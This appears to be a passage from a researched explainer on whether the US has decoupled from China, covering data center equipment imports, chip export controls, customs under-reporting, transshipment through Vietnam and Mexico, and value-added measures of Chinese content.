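The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* reports that China's share of US data center equipment imports fell from 41 percent in 2020 to 11 percent in 2025. The coalition, which campaigns for tariffs, credits tariffs and export controls for the shift. The share alone can't show how much of it they caused, because China's share can fall sharply even if no buyer leaves. If a country's equipment imports grew from $100 to $373, for example, while its purchases from China stayed at $41, China's share would fall from 41 to 11 percent.

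AI-related imports from Taiwan have grown from about $25 billion a year in late 2023 to $160 billion a year, according to Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*. Servers and related hardware made up almost a fifth of the $317 billion of goods that Mexico exported to the US from January to May 2026, the International Economic Law and Policy Blog (2026) reports, more than double the amount a year earlier. Mexico bought $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Some of the new trade with Mexico therefore begins in Taiwan.

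Michael Waugh, a Federal Reserve economist, thinks AI may have mattered more for US trade over the past year than the large changes in tariffs. According to Fortune (2026), he found that US imports excluding AI products were 14 percent below their typical 2023 level in January 2026.

Tariffs still influenced where the new equipment came from. In 2025 the US exempted electronics from its tariffs on Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam but charged 20 percent on Chinese computers, and computer imports fell only from China, according to Apricitas. With equal tariffs, data center operators might have bought some of their new equipment from China. Losing those possible sales is also a form of decoupling, even though buyers didn't move existing orders out of China.

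Bown's point also applies to the 2022 results for servers and other IT hardware. Imports from China fell in dollars, not just in market share, so growth elsewhere can't explain the decline. But at least a third of other suppliers' gain must have come from new demand or higher prices, because their gain exceeded China's loss by that amount.

### What the separation means for supply

A buyer that switches from Chinese to Taiwanese suppliers becomes less exposed to one government's policies but more exposed to an earthquake or a war around one island. Bown and Wang cite an estimate that TSMC made 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips and Samsung the other 8 percent. This concentration is one reason the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52 billion to support the American industry, including $2 billion for older chips. Bown and Wang warn that spreading production out is expensive, because smaller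 and more scattered plants lose the advantages of scale. American production can also be too concentrated. In February 2021, a winter storm knocked out three companies' chip plants around Austin, Texas.

Bown and Wang also worry that governments will use dependence as a weapon, as the US did when it made access to American machines conditional on dropping Huawei. In 2023 China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American company. It also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need. China produced 98 percent of the world's gallium in 2022, so American chipmakers would be vulnerable even if the US stopped buying Chinese chips. Transport Topics reported that the two governments agreed in their October 2025 truce to relax restrictions on technology and critical minerals, which suggests that both now see the controls partly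 as leverage.

The case for export controls rests mainly on security. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the aims of the 2022 rules include denying China the chips it needs for supercomputers and AI, and the American machines that have no foreign substitute. The lost sales may be justified if this delays Chinese weapons or surveillance systems by several years. China's lack of capacity for the most advanced chips in 2023 fits this argument, but it is weak evidence that the controls worked, because China was already behind when they began. Its chip industry started decades later than its rivals and had less experience and fewer skilled workers.

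Bown and Wang think it plausible that Chinese chip firms will fail to grow much, but they also think the controls could end up helping those firms. Chinese companies that once bought American chips now have a reason to buy Chinese ones, and SMIC made some advanced chips despite the restrictions. Chinese chipmakers are also investing heavily in older chips, which the controls don't cover. China imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). The controls on advanced chips may therefore be increasing American dependence on China for cheap ones.

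In 2020 Bown raised the alternative of keeping China dependent. The US would sell China all but the most sophisticated chips and withhold the machines and software needed to make them. American firms would keep the revenue that pays for their research, and Chinese plants would struggle to catch up. Bown asked whether such a policy could survive the political conflict but did not answer. Chinese customers might have left American suppliers even under this policy, because Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips before the trade war. Its 2014 plans called for domestic production to meet 80 percent of Chinese demand by 2030.

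Full separation would be expensive for American chip firms. A 2020 study that Bown and Wang cite estimated that these firms would lose $49 billion in revenue from Chinese device makers. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned the study and wanted government support, so it had an interest in a high number. The estimate also predates the AI boom, which has given some American designers plenty of other customers. Nvidia could probably absorb the loss more easily than Qualcomm, which depends on Chinese phone makers. Chip companies typically spend more than 10 percent of their revenue on research and development, so at that rate a $49 billion loss would also cut research funding by about $5 billion.

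## Do falling direct imports mean less dependence on China?

American dependence on China has probably fallen since 2017, but by much less than direct imports have. Economists broadly agree that China's share of recorded imports dropped, but they disagree about how many Chinese goods go unrecorded, how many are recorded as coming from another country, and how to count the Chinese parts in products from Vietnam or Mexico.

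### Other studies find the same fall in direct imports

Freund and colleagues link the decline in China's share to the tariffs. They used Bown's tariff list to sort more than 17,000 products into taxed and untaxed. Between 2017 and 2022, China did not fall behind other suppliers in untaxed products, but its sales of taxed products ended up about 41 percent lower than if they had kept pace. Bown's indices imply a relative decline of 42 percent. The close match is partly luck, because he adds up dollar values, while Freund and colleagues give every product the same weight.

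They also found little sign that production had moved to the US. Total imports of taxed products grew 32 percent, compared with 36 percent for untaxed ones. If American factories had taken over many of the orders that had gone to China, the gap would have been much wider.

Alfaro and Chor followed the shift into 2025, using Census Bureau data on more than 5,300 product categories to estimate how tariffs affected China's share of US imports over time. NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (2026), a summary of their paper, reports that China's share fell from about 21 percent in 2017 to 9 percent in the first eight months of 2025. It was last that low when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan each gained 3 to 5 percentage points. The average extra tariff, 20 percentage points, cut China's share of a product's imports by about 5 percentage points.

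The timing fits Bown's account of firms preparing alternatives in advance. Until 2020, China lost ground mainly in skill-intensive products and in products that other factories could quickly find capacity to make. From 2021 the decline spread to goods that suppliers make to one buyer's specifications, whose production is harder to move. Alfaro and Chor think firms waited to see whether the tariffs would last before giving up their relationships with these suppliers.

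### What the customs records miss

Both studies rely on US import records, which differ from Chinese export records. Hunter Clark of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compares the two in *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025).

| From the start of the trade war to 2024 | US records | Chinese records |
|---|---|---|
| Value of China's sales to the US | Down $66 billion, to $439 billion | Up $91 billion, to $524 billion |
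| China's share of US imports | Down 8.2 points, to 13.4 percent | Down 2.5 points |

Tariffs gave importers a reason to declare less than they paid. Clark cites an estimate that this under-reporting hid about $55 billion of Chinese imports in 2020. Chinese exporters also overstated their sales by about $12 billion that year to claim tax rebates at home. By 2024, small parcels may have mattered more. Under the de minimis rule, packages worth less than $800 entered the US duty-free, and the import statistics didn't include them. Clark thinks it highly plausible that Americans bought more than $50 billion of Chinese goods this way in 2024.

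Altogether he estimates that more than $100 billion of imports were missing from the US data, nearly all of them Chinese. Adding $100 billion to the 2024 figures would raise China's share from 13.4 to about 16 percent. The fall in China's share since the trade war began would still be large, but at less than 6 points it would be about two-thirds of the official decline.

The parcels also can't explain why recorded imports from China kept collapsing after Trump closed the exemption in 2025, as the economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, points out they did. If buyers had merely been hiding their purchases in small parcels, closing the exemption should have pushed recorded imports up. Chinese customs figures also show a drop in exports to the US, which were 27 percent lower in September 2025 than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). China's exports to the rest of the world were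 14.8 percent higher.

Under-reporting continued after the exemption ended. Clark and his colleague Gregory Simitian found in Liberty Street Economics' *In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (2026) that the gap between the two countries' records widened by another $25 billion in 2025. The most likely reason is that higher tariffs made it more profitable to understate the value of ordinary shipments. But $25 billion is less than a fifth of that year's recorded fall in imports from China, and the trade imbalance shrank in both countries' figures.

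Clark and Simitian also found a smaller gap in the opposite direction for Vietnam. US customs records more imports from Vietnam than Vietnam reports selling to the US. Importers may have declared some Chinese goods as Vietnamese.

### How much of the new trade is transshipment?

Transshipment means sending a Chinese product through a third country, with little or no processing, to avoid the tariff on China. A Chinese lamp that is only relabeled in Vietnam still counts as Chinese, so the importer owes the US tariff on Chinese goods. If most of Vietnam's new exports to the US were transshipped, the fall in direct imports from China would largely reflect Chinese goods arriving by another route.

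Some economists conclude from overall trade balances that Chinese goods must still be reaching America by another route. The overall US trade deficit was about $1.2 trillion in both 2024 and 2025, while China's overall surplus grew from $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Smith replies that the balances would look the same if China had found other customers and the US had found other suppliers, which could have happened.

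In June 2025, Brookings compared China's trade under tariffs with Russia's trade under Western export controls. German goods had kept reaching Russia through third countries, and this rerouting appeared to make up for the entire fall in direct sales. Brookings reasoned that if Russia could get around export controls, China could probably get around tariffs. The comparison is a good reason to look for transshipment, but it doesn't measure how much there is.

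The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects five estimates of transshipment, ranging from $40 billion to $303 billion a year. The lowest is from Goldman Sachs, which tried to isolate rerouted goods. The highest, from the data firm Altana, is a broad measure of trade that might be affected, and it about equals all recorded direct US imports from China in 2025. The White House acknowledges that the estimates use different definitions and that some of the shift away from China reflects real changes in production. Mary Lovely of PIIE said the figures lacked an "empirical basis". Grant-Chapman (2026), in *Transshipment Crackdowns Won’t Fix the U.S.-China Trade Imbalance*, also disputes the White House's diagnosis.

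DiPippo (2025), a China researcher at the think tank RAND, tested product by product whether Chinese goods were being transshipped, or sent to the US through other countries. If Chinese lamps were passing through Vietnam, China's lamp sales to the US should fall, while its lamp sales to Vietnam and Vietnam's lamp sales to the US should rise. Most products didn't fit this pattern. According to Noahpinion, DiPippo estimates that transshipment accounts for at most 18 percent of China's lost exports to the US. He treats the figure as a maximum because some of the matching goods stayed in Vietnam. It could still be too low, since the test would miss exporters who also changed the product code. DiPippo calculates that Chinese exporters found new markets for about 80 percent of their lost American sales.

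Estimates of rerouting through Vietnam alone depend on how closely researchers can trace the goods. In *Trade Rerouting during the US–China Trade War*, Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues (2025) get $15.9 billion when they match imports from China to exports to the United States nationally, $6.3 billion when they match them within each province, and $1.6 billion within each firm. They prefer the provincial figure. The firm figure is probably too low, since one company can import goods and another can relabel them, and the national figure is probably too high, since companies at opposite ends of Vietnam are unlikely to work together this way.

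In *Just passing through?*, Zou and Gong (2026) used Vietnamese shipping records from 2018 and 2019 to separate transshipment from manufacturing. They followed 1,360 firms that already exported to the US in 2017. Some of these firms happened to sell products that the US then taxed heavily when they came from China, so they had the most to gain from the trade war. Zou and Gong compared them with firms that sold less affected products. They counted a firm as transshipping if it bought finished goods from China and sold finished goods of the same broad type to the US without importing any Chinese parts of that type. They counted it as processing if it bought parts or materials and sold finished goods.

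Transshipment rose as soon as the tariffs began, since changing a label takes little time. In the third quarter of 2018, the more exposed firms' purchases of finished Chinese goods rose 29 percent relative to those of less exposed firms, and the matching sales to the US rose 35 percent. Processing took longer, since a company will set up an assembly line only if it expects the tariff to last. It rose only after May 2019, when the US raised its tariff on the largest group of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 percent. By the third quarter of that year, purchases of Chinese parts were up 66 percent and the matching sales to the US were up 98 percent.

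So both things happened, and by late 2019 processing had grown more. However, these results are growth rates, so we can't tell from them what share of Vietnam's exports was really Chinese. The product types are also very broad, so a firm that imported Chinese hair dryers for local shops and exported phones could count as a transshipper. And the number of active firms in the sample fell from 880 to 616 in the third quarter of 2019, when the estimated effects peaked, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

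### Counting the Chinese parts

Processing poses a harder problem for import statistics, which can be accurate and still leave out Chinese parts. Suppose a factory in Vietnam assembles a $500 phone from $200 of Chinese parts and $240 of parts from other countries, and adds $60 of its own work. US customs correctly records a $500 import from Vietnam and nothing from China.

Economists use input-output tables to find the Chinese value added, the part of a product's value created in China. These tables list how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry. The Vietnamese electronics industry's purchases show that 40 cents of each dollar of phones goes to Chinese parts makers. The table also lists what those parts makers buy, so economists can repeat the step. If the parts makers spent $30 of their $200 on Korean chips, that $30 counts as Korean. If the Korean chipmaker spent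 $5 of it on Chinese chemicals, that $5 counts as Chinese. Leaving aside any Chinese materials in the other parts, China's contribution is 200 – 30 + 5 = $175.

The standard calculation does this for every product at once:

Chinese value added = v × (f + Af + A²f + A³f + …)

Here f lists the goods Americans buy, and A records how much of each input an industry needs per dollar of output. Af is the parts in those goods, A²f is the inputs into those parts, and so on. Multiplying by v keeps only the share of each industry's output that is wages, profits and other income earned in China.

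Now suppose that before the tariffs a Chinese factory had assembled the same phone for the same $60.

| | Assembled in China | Assembled in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded import from China | $500 | $0 |
| Chinese value added | $235 | $175 |

Direct imports from China fall to zero, but Chinese value added falls by only about a quarter. The old import figure also overstated China's role, because customs counted the Korean chips and other foreign parts as Chinese.

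*Made with China* (Lovely and Wan 2026) applied this method to all US imports, using Asian Development Bank tables for 2007 to 2024. The Peterson Institute (2026) reports that China's share of direct imports fell by 7 percentage points between 2017 and 2024, while its share of the value added in US imports fell by only 2 points. However, the tables use industry averages, so they count phones bound for America as having the same Chinese content as other electronics from the same country. This may be wrong when tariffs give exporters a reason to fill American orders differently.

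China Daily's *Tariffs largely failed to curb reliance on China* (2026) misreports this drop of 2 percentage points in China's share as a fall of only about 2 percent in Chinese exports reaching the US. If China's share of value added fell from 16 to 14 percent, it fell by an eighth. Total US imports also grew by 5.7 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, or nearly half in total. China's smaller share of this larger total would be worth about 29 percent more in dollars, so Chinese sales measured by value added may well have risen.

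Most of the decline in China's share of value added seems to be recent. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Share of U.S. Imports Has Plunged* (2026) reports that this share fell from 15.7 to 15.3 percent between 2017 and 2022, while China's direct share of imports fell from 21 to 16 percent. If these figures are comparable with Lovely and Wan's, three-quarters or more of the 2-point fall came after 2022. Pandemic purchases probably hid an earlier decline. China has also learned to make components it once bought from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which raises the Chinese content of a phone wherever a company assembles it.

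Other evidence suggests that factories kept using Chinese parts after production moved out of China. Freund and colleagues found that, in products where China lost the most ground, US imports grew faster from countries that already had two-way trade with China in similar goods. Zou and Gong found that exposed Vietnamese firms bought more from local suppliers, many of which used Chinese inputs. The Chinese content of these local purchases more than doubled in late 2019, but total local purchases grew faster, so Vietnamese producers gained as well.

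Lovely and Wan's data end before the 2025 tariffs, and comparable figures for that year aren't out yet, but Clark and Simitian offer an early clue. In 2025 the US trade deficit in laptops and tablets fell by $24 billion with China and rose by $21 billion with Southeast Asia. China's surplus with Southeast Asia in electronics grew by nearly $70 billion, and $47 billion of that came from components such as processors, memory chips and displays. Some of these components went into data center equipment rather than laptops. Still, the figures are much more consistent with final assembly leaving China than with the whole supply chain leaving.

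### Does it count if only the assembly moved?

In Noahpinion's *Decoupling isn't phoney*, Smith disputes The Economist's argument that decoupling is "phoney" because America's new suppliers depend on Chinese inputs. He accepts that they do, but he thinks moving assembly out of China is a real, partial reduction in dependence. In the hypothetical phone example, $60 of work has left China for good if the Vietnamese factory stays open. Countries that assemble foreign parts can also learn to make them, as China did, and Smith sees some signs that Vietnam is beginning to do the same.

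Lovely says of the same shift that "basically, this decoupling is not happening". She estimates that about a quarter of what Americans consume from China now arrives indirectly. Dependence may be higher still, because Chinese companies own some of the factories in Vietnam and Mexico, and trade statistics don't include the profits that flow back to China. Lovely adds that the indirect routes raise costs for American manufacturers, who now pay more than their German or Japanese competitors for supply chains that still rely on China.

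Better data could settle some of these disputes, such as how much importers under-declare, how many Vietnamese lamps are really Chinese, and whether China's share of value added fell in 2025. But Smith and Lovely could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the US has begun to decouple. Smith counts a first step away from China as decoupling, while Lovely wants to see a substantial fall in what Americans buy from China, directly or through other countries.

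If the concern is that American spending enriches China, value added is a better guide than direct imports because it tracks where the money ends up. If the concern is that a blockade or a new tariff might stop finished goods from leaving Chinese ports, direct imports matter more, and the US is safer than it was in 2017. Neither measure is much help if China cuts off exports of a particular component, because the lack of even a cheap part can stop production, as happened at car plants during the chip shortage. Lovely and Wan therefore recommend finding the chokepoints and building up competitive suppliers for them, which requires knowing which parts a buyer could get elsewhere and how quickly.
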